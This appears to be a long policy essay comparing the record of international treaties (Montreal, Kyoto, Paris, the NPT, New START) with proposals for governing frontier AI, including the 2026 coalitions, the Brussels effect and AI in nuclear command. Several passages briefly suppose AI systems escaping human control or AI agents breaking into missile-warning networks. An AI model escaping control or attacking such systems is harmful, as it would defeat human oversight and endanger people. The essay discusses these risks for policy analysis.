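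Whether an agreement appears to change what states do can depend on how researchers study it. Members of the International Monetary Fund may accept a duty, under Article VIII of its rules, not to restrict payments for foreign trade. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that governments imposed fewer restrictions if they had accepted this duty. In 2005, Jana von Stein modelled the decision to accept, and most of the effect disappeared, partly because the Fund encouraged countries to sign only when they were ready to comply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then matched signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and found the effect again.

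### A review of 224 studies

The broadest attempt to measure what treaties do is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022). They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Steven Hoffman recounts for Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effect with numbers. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. They had published their planned comparisons in advance, in the protocol *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

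Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour, possibly because repressive governments sign such treaties to gain diplomatic credit.

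Poirier and Hoffman found in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help. Enforcement here means measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also seemed to do better. Poirier suggested to Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that small groups may be more like-minded and their members may hold one another to account more easily.

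These findings cast doubt on relying on pledges and peer review, but they are weaker than the paper's title suggests. To combine very different outcomes, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This measures confidence that an effect exists rather than its size, so a tiny effect in a huge data set can score higher than a large one in a small data set. Poirier and Hoffman also concede that many treaties may not have been studied well enough. An average over dozens of treaties is a poor guide to one with an unusual design. Selection could explain the result on enforcement, since governments may accept penalties mainly where they already mean to comply.

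They also found that the measured effects were largest around the time of signing, before the treaty had legal force. Poirier thinks the attention and contacts that come with negotiation may change behaviour by themselves. But the same pattern would appear if governments were about to change course anyway.

Newer reviews focus on the national laws that carry out treaties rather than on the treaties themselves. In 2024 Annika Stechemesser, Nicolas Koch and colleagues looked for sudden breaks in the emissions of 41 countries that had adopted about 1,500 climate policies between them. They found 63 large reductions, mostly after governments had combined several measures. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reviewed more than 220 climate policies in 2026 and found that many had cut emissions, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). National policies can therefore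 work, but it is much harder to establish how many of them governments adopted because of a treaty.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the success to which other environmental treaties are compared. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Countries have phased out 98% of these substances, according to the Earth.Org article *Lessons for COP30*.

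The protocol used both remedies from the ten-state example. It banned trade in CFCs with non-members, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries' extra costs. China and India then joined. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* describes the effect as positive feedback, because each new member increased the pressure on those still outside.

The Montreal Protocol also addressed an easier problem than a climate treaty does. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell the replacements. In the late 1980s, American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers, even if no other country acted. By that estimate, the United States had no reason to free-ride. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler pointed out in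 1997 that many countries had cut their CFC emissions early and by more than the protocol required. They suspected that it largely formalized cuts these countries were already willing to make. That is plausible for rich countries in the first years, but it explains much less of what poorer countries did later with money from the protocol's fund.

Violations of the CFC ban are hard to hide because CFCs can be measured in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again.

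### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol's compliance record overstates its success. All 36 countries that took full part in its first period, from 2008 to 2012, met their targets, although nine had to buy credits from abroad. Russia and Ukraine were allowed to emit as much as they had in 1990, but their emissions had already fallen far below that level after Soviet industry collapsed. Worldwide, CO2 emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

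The Kyoto Protocol's penalty was easy to avoid. A country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. Canada, which was going to miss by a wide margin, announced in 2011 that it was leaving.

Estimates of Kyoto's effect on emissions vary. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to correct for differences between countries that took on Kyoto targets and those that did not. Governments that favour international law tend to join both Kyoto and the court, but the court does not affect emissions. Aichele and Felbermayr found that countries with targets emitted about 7% less at home but imported more goods whose production emitted carbon, so their total footprint hardly changed. Nada Maamoun compared countries' emissions with a statistical estimate of what they would have been without Kyoto, and also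 found a cut of about 7%. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler used a similar method and found very little effect. The fairest reading seems to be that Kyoto modestly cut emissions at home and that imports partly offset the cut.

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, UNEP projected 3–3.5°C of warming this century, according to Anews' *World still headed for 2.5C of warming despite new climate pledges* (2025). Its recent estimates are lower, but they have stopped improving:

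| UNEP report | If governments keep their pledges | With current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

Changes of method account for 0.1°C of the improvement in projected warming in 2025, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). In 2026 the outlook under countries' pledges got worse, mainly because the United States formally left the Paris Agreement and UNEP revised its figures for past emissions. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that the gap between pledges and policies narrowed because UNEP had stopped counting the American pledge, while policies elsewhere had hardly caught up with pledges.

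To limit peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, the world would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but current pledges would cut them by 11–15%. Emissions were about 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, almost unchanged from the year before. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, 70% of the total increase among countries whose emissions went up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026).

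It is hard to tell how much of the improvement since 2015 the Paris Agreement caused. Renewable capacity has grown three times as fast as expected in 2015, and solar power seven times as fast. Falling prices explain a lot of that growth, though national targets helped create the demand that lowered prices. An experiment by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg avoids the selection problem by randomly assigning groups of players to play with or without a review of their pledges. Groups that expected a review announced higher targets and pledges but contributed hardly any more. This is suggestive at most, because players in a laboratory do not face voters or journalists. Barrett told Inside Climate News, in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, that countries want some assurance that others will contribute, which he thinks the agreement does not provide.

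### The bombs that nobody built

In March 1963 President Kennedy worried that there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, with more than 12,200 warheads, according to Fox News' *The world's top nuclear powers have no arsenal limits*. Kennedy's forecast can't establish how many there would have been without the NPT, although the treaty's supporters often credit it with the difference. American protection and pressure may also explain why some states didn't build weapons. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to drop a secret weapons programme.

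Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found in 2007 that members of the NPT were less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme, but that the treaty's growth had not reduced proliferation worldwide. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu accounted for each government's general willingness to make commitments, which they estimated from its record of joining other treaties, and still found that NPT members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. This is reasonably good evidence that the treaty restrained some of its members. However, so few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons that a few cases can sway the statistics, and Iraq, Libya and North Korea all tried while they were parties to the treaty.

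### New START and its end

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. The number had been around 12,000 at the height of the Cold War, according to Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators (NPR, *For the first time in decades*, 2026). The treaty did not cover warheads in storage or shorter-range weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States.

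Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads after their hosts uncovered its front end. The two sides also exchanged data twice a year and told each other when they moved a weapon, more than 25,000 times in all.

Most verification under New START stopped long before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's limits, according to The Independent's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires*. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for another year. Trump did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer made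 sense while China was building up its forces (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)).

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The talks on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in November have no timetable, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* (Mint). China still wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepts any limits (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*).

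Published estimates do not yet show a sharp increase in arsenals. The United States and Russia each deploy about 1,700 warheads, which is above the old limit partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. In November each country still had more than 5,000 warheads in total, and China had more than 600. But the start of an arms race would be hard to detect, because the United States and Russia could add stored warheads to missiles that now carry fewer than they can hold. Satellite images show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads are inside a missile.

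The treaty's last three years support both sides of the argument over whether states join only treaties that ask for what they would do anyway. Russia and the United States said they were keeping to the limits even though no inspectors were checking, which suggests the limits suited them. But American officials could no longer confirm the Russian numbers, and military planners who cannot count a rival's warheads tend to assume the worst.

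### What AI has in common with the successes

| What helped | Example | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A handful of companies made most CFCs | Present: about ten leading developers, and even fewer makers of the best chips |
| Visible cheating | CFCs in the air | Partly: large data centres are visible, better training methods are not |
| A cost for staying out | The ozone treaty's trade ban | Possible through chip exports, but no AI treaty uses it |
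| A substitute, or money to switch | Replacement chemicals and the ozone fund | Missing for anyone who wants the most capable model |
| A benefit from acting alone | American gains from cutting CFCs | Disputed |

The last row matters most because the ten-state example may not fit AI. Suppose that one escaped system could ruin everyone, so holding back is worth 10 to each state, but only if all ten do it. Holding back still takes 4.5 from each state, so each gains a net 5.5 if they all do it. If one state doesn't, it ends up with 0 and the other nine each lose 4.5. A government that believed this would not want to cheat, but it would want proof that the others were holding back, because if they weren't, it would lose 4.5 for nothing.

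If one government thinks it can keep its systems under control and values winning the race at 8, it will go ahead, since 8 is more than 5.5. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists such races among the things that make every kind of AI risk worse, along with failures to coordinate even when everyone agrees on the problem. Penalties could close the gap of 2.5, and so could convincing evidence that the systems cannot be controlled. The ozone negotiators had similarly convincing evidence about CFCs.

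### Evidence that could settle the argument

How states behave once a treaty no longer binds them is almost as informative about its effect as how they behave after joining. If the United States and Russia stay near 1,550 deployed warheads for several years without New START, the treaty mostly reflected what they wanted anyway, but if both start adding warheads to their missiles, it was restraining them. Neither side has inspected the other's missiles since 2020, so outsiders will have to rely on estimates. The American exit from the Paris Agreement is easier to observe but harder to interpret, because the same government also kept old coal plants open and ended tax credits for wind and solar power, and it would probably have done both inside the agreement.

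Researchers could better measure the next treaty's effect by recording beforehand what each state is likely to do without it. Independent forecasters could publish their estimates before the signing, and anyone could later compare them with what happened. For AI, governments could ask developers to file their plans for testing and security with an auditor before talks begin. Companies that expected this comparison would have some reason to understate their plans to make their later efforts look like concessions, so the auditor would also need to see their budgets.

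## Can rules work when the most powerful states stay outside them?

The states that stay outside rules on frontier AI and nuclear weapons are often the ones whose behaviour matters most. Some European politicians believe that a group of willing countries, backed by the EU's market, can write rules that the rest of the world eventually follows. Sceptics answer that rules without the United States, China or Russia mainly restrain countries that already posed little danger. They point to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

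### Two forms of the Brussels effect

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules abroad. In its de facto form, a company follows an EU rule everywhere because making separate versions of its product would cost more. Apple gave its new iPhones a USB-C socket worldwide in 2023, before an EU deadline, although only Europe required it. In the de jure form, a foreign government adopts a similar rule, as Brazil did in 2018 with a data protection law modelled on the EU's. Companies that already follow the EU rule may lobby for such a law so that their local rivals face the same costs.

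According to Bradford, the de facto form requires a large market, regulators able to enforce the rules, and stricter rules than elsewhere. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers, and companies must find it hard to treat Europe separately.

Suppose following a rule costs a developer €20 million for its European users and another €60 million for everyone else, while making a separate European version costs €30 million. The developer will make the separate version, or leave Europe if it earns less than €50 million there. But if following the rule elsewhere costs nothing extra, as with a safety test run once on the whole model, the developer has no reason to make a separate version.

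Companies can often split digital services easily by region. When the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights to customers worldwide, but Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company to its American one, which put them outside the EU's rules.

Governments may also copy EU law because they want easier access to the EU's market or lack the staff to write a complex law from scratch. They are less likely to copy it if a strong domestic industry opposes it.

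### AI rules beyond Europe

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted that parts of the AI Act would spread both de facto, as companies follow them outside the EU, and de jure, as other governments adopt similar rules. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice is well suited to spreading de facto, because when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google tests a model for the AI Office, the results also apply to the model it sells in India or Brazil.

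It is harder to show that the EU caused the testing. All three companies had published safety frameworks by May 2024, more than a year before the Code was ready, and its drafters borrowed from such frameworks. The Code added deadlines, reports to a regulator and a legal reason to keep testing. These additions could matter a great deal if competition tempts companies to test less, but nobody can yet measure their effect.

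Other protections have stayed in Europe. In 2025 Meta gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their public posts to train AI, because EU data protection law required it, but Americans had no such right. Companies can also withhold products from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with a model that handled both images and text, citing unpredictable regulation.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the clearest de jure counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Its category of "high-impact" AI is much like the EU's high-risk one. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, which would not deter a frontier developer. Japan chose a law without penalties.

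California's 2025 law on frontier AI is closer to the EU's Code. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and fines are capped at $1 million per violation. Legislators drew on the companies' existing practices as well as European rules, so the law is only partly an example of the Brussels effect. It may still do more for safety than any similar law, because most of the leading developers are in California.

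### Carbon prices beyond Europe

CBAM gives other governments a more direct reason to follow the EU, because importers can deduct a carbon price paid abroad. Turkey, which sells about 40% of its exports to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that set up a permit market, and its officials have cited CBAM as a reason. Britain agreed in May 2025 to work towards linking its permit market to the EU's, which would exempt its exporters from CBAM.

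China extended its carbon permit market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. The EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) covers all three, but China had planned to include heavy industry before the EU proposed the charge, so CBAM probably affected the timing more than the decision. In November 2025 the EU, China and Brazil, but not the United States, joined a coalition to make carbon markets more compatible.

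The deduction does much less to encourage a high carbon price than a low one. Suppose a country makes 10 million tonnes of steel, emits two tonnes of CO2 for each, and sells a fifth of the steel to the EU. Once free permits have ended, an EU charge of €80 per tonne of CO2 would cost importers €320 million a year. If the country set its own price at €80, its treasury would collect that €320 million, but its steelmakers would also pay €1.28 billion on the steel they sell elsewhere. At a price of €10, the treasury would collect €40 million that would otherwise go to the EU, and steelmakers would pay €160 million on their other steel. Chinese permits have usually cost about a tenth to a fifth as much as European ones.

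The AI Act has no similar deduction. A government that tests models at home does not save its developers any work in Europe. The EU could change this by accepting test results from trusted foreign institutes, which would give other countries a practical reason to build such institutes.

### The coalitions of 2026

European governments also tried diplomacy. On 21 September 2026, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the statement in which Canada and others asked for a new international institution. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Spain, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa.

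The signatories want companies to accept compulsory tests before releasing a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Ursula von der Leyen signed the statement as president of the Commission, but only eight of the EU's 27 members were among the first signatories. The United States, China, Britain and France were all missing (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The statement is not binding and does not ask for a slowdown, although the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for one days earlier (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call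 for control*).

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison. This is good advice for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, but prosecutors can act only after a system has done harm, which would be too late to prevent a permanent loss of control.

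President Macron followed on 9 November with a Paris Call for AI safety. Six countries signed it (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain), along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public store of non-sensitive test results. Developers also promised ways to shut down their systems, and governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026)).

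The signatories agreed to follow safety standards across a model's whole life, which would include the testing period that the AI Act may not cover. However, national authorities set or recognise these standards, and American authorities require little. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks means of enforcement. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian government's version leaves it out. Arab48 noted that the list of participants included the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but no official EU representative.

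China has set up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Members include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, and the organisation is independent of the UN (Caixin Global, *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations*, 2026). WAICO had not settled its leadership or governance by August. Kazakhstan co-founded WAICO and also signed the Norwegian and Finnish statement, so joining one group need not rule out joining the other.

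| Initiative | Backers | Main purpose | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, July 2026 | 37 countries, including China and Russia | Cooperation on AI and its governance | United States |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the Commission's president | Compulsory testing, shared incident reports, a possible new institution | United States, China, Britain, France |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries, 10 companies and 4 research or campaign groups | Common evaluations and ways to shut systems down | United States, China, Britain; Google, Meta, xAI |
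| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | United States and 9 partners | Secure supply chains for AI | China |
| Manchester Compact, planned for November 2027 | Britain, as president of the G20 | Human control of AI | Not yet open for signature |

### Ways to bring the great powers in

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested that the UN consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, like the one for climate change. In a framework convention, states first agree on a goal, regular meetings and reporting, and leave binding duties to later agreements. The United States and China joined the UN climate convention of 1992 on those terms. But the first binding emission limits, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005, and a 13-year wait would be far too long for AI.

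China might accept such a process. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that states should reach early agreement on a global framework based on consensus. In the same meeting, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against any drift towards global governance, according to The Irish Times. After meeting Xi, Trump said he would rather not cooperate closely because the United States was "leading by a lot", though the two had just agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

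The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027, when Britain will chair the group, whose members include the United States, China, Russia and the EU (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). Under 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, people would have to be able to notice when an AI system goes wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check their work. The AI Security Institute, Britain's public testing body, is to propose standards. The G20 works by consensus, so Burnham may have to accept a weaker text if he wants the United States to sign.

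The EU renewed its push for a global pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. It hopes a weaker Trump and public anger at technology companies will make agreement easier, according to a Financial Times article that Uuk summarises. Von der Leyen expects work with Congress to take time. EU ministers discussed a pact again on 1 December. Hungary, which had already proposed placing outside evaluators in AI laboratories, said the EU should take a common position and initiate an agreement (UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). National leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

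The EU may be expecting too much from the election. Only the president can negotiate and ratify a treaty, and the Senate must approve it by a two-thirds vote. Congress could require American developers to test their models, but the law would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. More money for testing is a more realistic aim, as the American institute that evaluates AI receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

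### Pressure from Washington

The United States also tries to stop European rules from spreading. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December his trade representative threatened fees on European service companies and named Mistral and SAP as possible targets. Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, said in September 2026 that Washington would not let anyone regulate American companies so heavily that they could not outpace China (Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*).

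These threats can outweigh anything the AI Office does to a single developer. The EU sells goods worth about €530 billion a year to the United States, so each extra percentage point of tariff adds about €5 billion in duties. That is more than four times the maximum fine on an AI company with a turnover of €40 billion. American importers pay the duties, but European exporters lose sales. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 2023, allows it to restrict foreign companies' access to its services market and public contracts. Using it would require a qualified majority of governments, some of which depend heavily on American protection.

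The EU has already made some concessions under trade pressure. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the Commission promised to work on more flexibility in CBAM. On AI, Virkkunen said in September 2026 that the EU would keep applying its own rules while it pursued an international agreement, according to the Armenian news site Mitk.

The United States also offers cooperation. Pax Silica, an American-led alliance launched in December 2025, aims to secure the minerals, chips and energy that AI needs and to reduce its members' reliance on China. In March 2026, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, pressed the EU to join and called laws such as the AI Act "innovation killers". EU governments at first refused to let the Commission open talks, although Sweden and Greece had joined on their own (InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026)).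 The EU joined in June.

In November the United States asked its partners to sign a broader declaration on economic security. European governments objected that "sensitive technologies" was too vague and could oblige them to follow future American export bans. They also feared that a working group on innovation-friendly regulation would become a way to press for changes to the AI Act, according to Key4biz's *Pax Silica, l'UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA*. The Commission wanted a note explaining that "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, meant artificial intelligence in the EU.

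The United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. They proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and one on security and resilience (Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026)). The EU had not signed by the next day, though Helberg expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign within a week (News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026)).

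The declaration is not binding, and Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* describes better information on shared weaknesses as its main benefit for Europe. The EU's caution about the working group on regulation seems justified, given what Helberg has said about the AI Act. Yet the alliance includes many of the countries that make advanced chips and the equipment for them. If the United States ever wanted a verified limit on AI, these countries could help track the hardware.

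### Climate cooperation without the United States

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, from November 2020 to February 2021 and again in January 2026. No other country had followed it by the time the second withdrawal took effect. In September 2025, China announced its first target for an absolute cut in emissions, though only to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. About two dozen American state governors continued to work towards the agreement's goals.

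This time the US withdrawal goes further, because in January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention and the IPCC. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to return to the agreement would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would need a new Senate vote.

The lost money has been hard to replace. The United States reported $11 billion in climate finance for developing countries in 2024, roughly a tenth of what rich countries provide. In 2025 it cancelled $4 billion that it had promised but not paid to the Green Climate Fund, the largest UN-backed climate fund. Michael Bloomberg's foundation offered to cover the American share of the UN climate secretariat's budget, a tiny sum by comparison. Germany, France and Britain were cutting foreign aid at the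 same time.

The effect on emissions comes mostly from American domestic policy. In 2025 the research firm Rhodium Group projected that American emissions in 2035 would be 26–35% below their 2005 level. A year earlier it had projected 38–56%. The midpoints differ by about 1.1 billion tonnes a year, nearly 2% of world emissions. UNEP estimated in 2025 that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would add about 0.1°C to the warming it projected under countries' pledges.

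Climate cooperation survived without the United States because it produces only about 11% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so the other parties can still work on nearly nine-tenths of them. An AI agreement without the United States would leave out the companies with the strongest models. If China also stayed out, the agreement would cover hardly any developers near the frontier.

### What a coalition can do alone

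| Function | Can a coalition do it without the United States and China? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models on sale | Yes, if access to its market depends on it | Developers may delay or withhold models |
| Sharing incident reports | Largely, since victims can report attacks too | Accidents inside foreign laboratories may stay secret |
| Restricting market access | Yes | The coalition's own businesses lose the model |
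| Limiting its own developers | Yes | They are rarely the most advanced |
| Verifying a worldwide limit on development | No | Inspectors need access to American and Chinese data centres |

Rules for every company that sells in a coalition's market may do more for its safety than strict limits on its own companies. Suppose eight foreign developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and two less advanced developers inside the coalition each have a 0.1% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 7.9% a year. Shutting down both domestic developers would lower it only to 7.7%. If testing rules cut the risk by a fifth at the domestic developers and at six foreign ones that want to sell there, it would fall to about 6.8%. Most of the risk would remain, and the gain depends on whether the tests work.

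A coalition that included the Netherlands could affect AI development everywhere through the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If ASML stopped selling and servicing these machines, the worldwide supply of new advanced chips would eventually shrink. But the machines depend on American components, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence. Chips already in data centres would also keep running, so laboratories could go on training models for years.

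A verified limit on AI development would require both the United States and China to admit inspectors. Even before they agree to that, willing countries could test chip registries and inspection methods in their own data centres. If an accident later persuaded Washington and Beijing to negotiate, they could start from procedures that had already been tested.

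## One system for all three risks, or a separate one for each?

Governments deal with nuclear weapons, climate change and AI through separate treaties and agencies, usually under different ministries. Kinninmont and colleagues see this as a weakness. They found bodies working on individual risks but none responsible for existential threats as a whole, and they want governments to treat the dangers as a connected system. Orback (2026) also argues in *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* that nobody can manage climate change, weapons of mass destruction and military AI in isolation.

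A formula in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) helps to explain the concern:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

AI can raise all three factors at once by helping attackers, adding flaws to the systems they attack, and leaving people less time to limit the damage. If it raised each factor by 20%, the risk would grow by 73%, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73. A ministry that tracked only one factor would see only a 20% increase.

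Other researchers prefer narrower agreements. In 2011 the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that a loose set of climate institutions could adapt better than one comprehensive treaty, and Barrett wanted separate agreements even for individual gases. A narrow agreement involves fewer ministries, and its inspectors know what to look for. But it can still be slow to negotiate. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and in November 2026 agreed only to keep talking, as Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reported.

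### AI in nuclear command

Before a government uses nuclear weapons, it has to assess the threat, weigh its options and send an order. Software can search satellite and radar data for signs of a launch faster than analysts can, and decision-support systems can combine intelligence reports and recommend responses. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than half as long, so a president might have only a few minutes to decide.

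Faster analysis could give the president more time to think, or less if each side expects the other to act sooner. Denise Garcia, writing for the Global Challenges Foundation, fears that leaders would feel compelled to approve a strike before they fully understood the situation.

Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, and the system never misses one but wrongly reports an attack on one day in 10,000. Over 100,000 days it would raise about ten false alarms and one true one, so about 91% of its alarms would be false. An officer can compare the alarm with other evidence, as Petrov did in 1983. But people who work with a usually reliable machine tend to stop questioning it, which psychologists call automation bias. Developers also have no data from a real nuclear attack, so they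 would have to train the system largely on simulations.

Some satellites and networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Wilfred Wan, also writing for the Global Challenges Foundation, warns that this makes it harder to tell what an attacker meant to hit. If AI agents broke into a network that carried missile warnings, its owner could mistake the break-in for the start of a nuclear attack.

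In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such agreement between their countries, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). A year later, the UN General Assembly demanded human control over much more than that decision.

| Text | Who accepts it | What humans should control |
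|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Franco-British policy | France, Britain | Every action critical to informing and carrying out the decision |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, 2025 | 118 states, but none of the five recognised nuclear powers | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | United States, China | Major military operations |

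Under the 2024 statement, a president could make the final decision but still rely entirely on software for the warning and the list of options. The Franco-British wording covers those earlier steps. The 2026 understanding is the vaguest. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) refers only to keeping AI under human control in general. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

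The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) urged nuclear powers to publish policies ruling out autonomous launch decisions. France, Britain, Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea were among the nine states that voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. France and Britain had already promised human control of their nuclear weapons, so their votes probably had more to do with keeping the Assembly from making rules for them than with wanting to automate their arsenals. The resolution is not binding, but *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, describes it as a platform for further talks.

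Existing institutions do not fully cover this danger. The UN's scientific panel on AI is not allowed to study military uses, and the EU's AI Act excludes them. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, separate from their channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Officials would need both at once if escaped AI agents disrupted a missile-warning network. A new world body could not force the nuclear powers to reveal their command software, but those powers could close much of the gap themselves by connecting the two channels and bringing AI specialists into their nuclear talks.

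### AI's electricity and the climate
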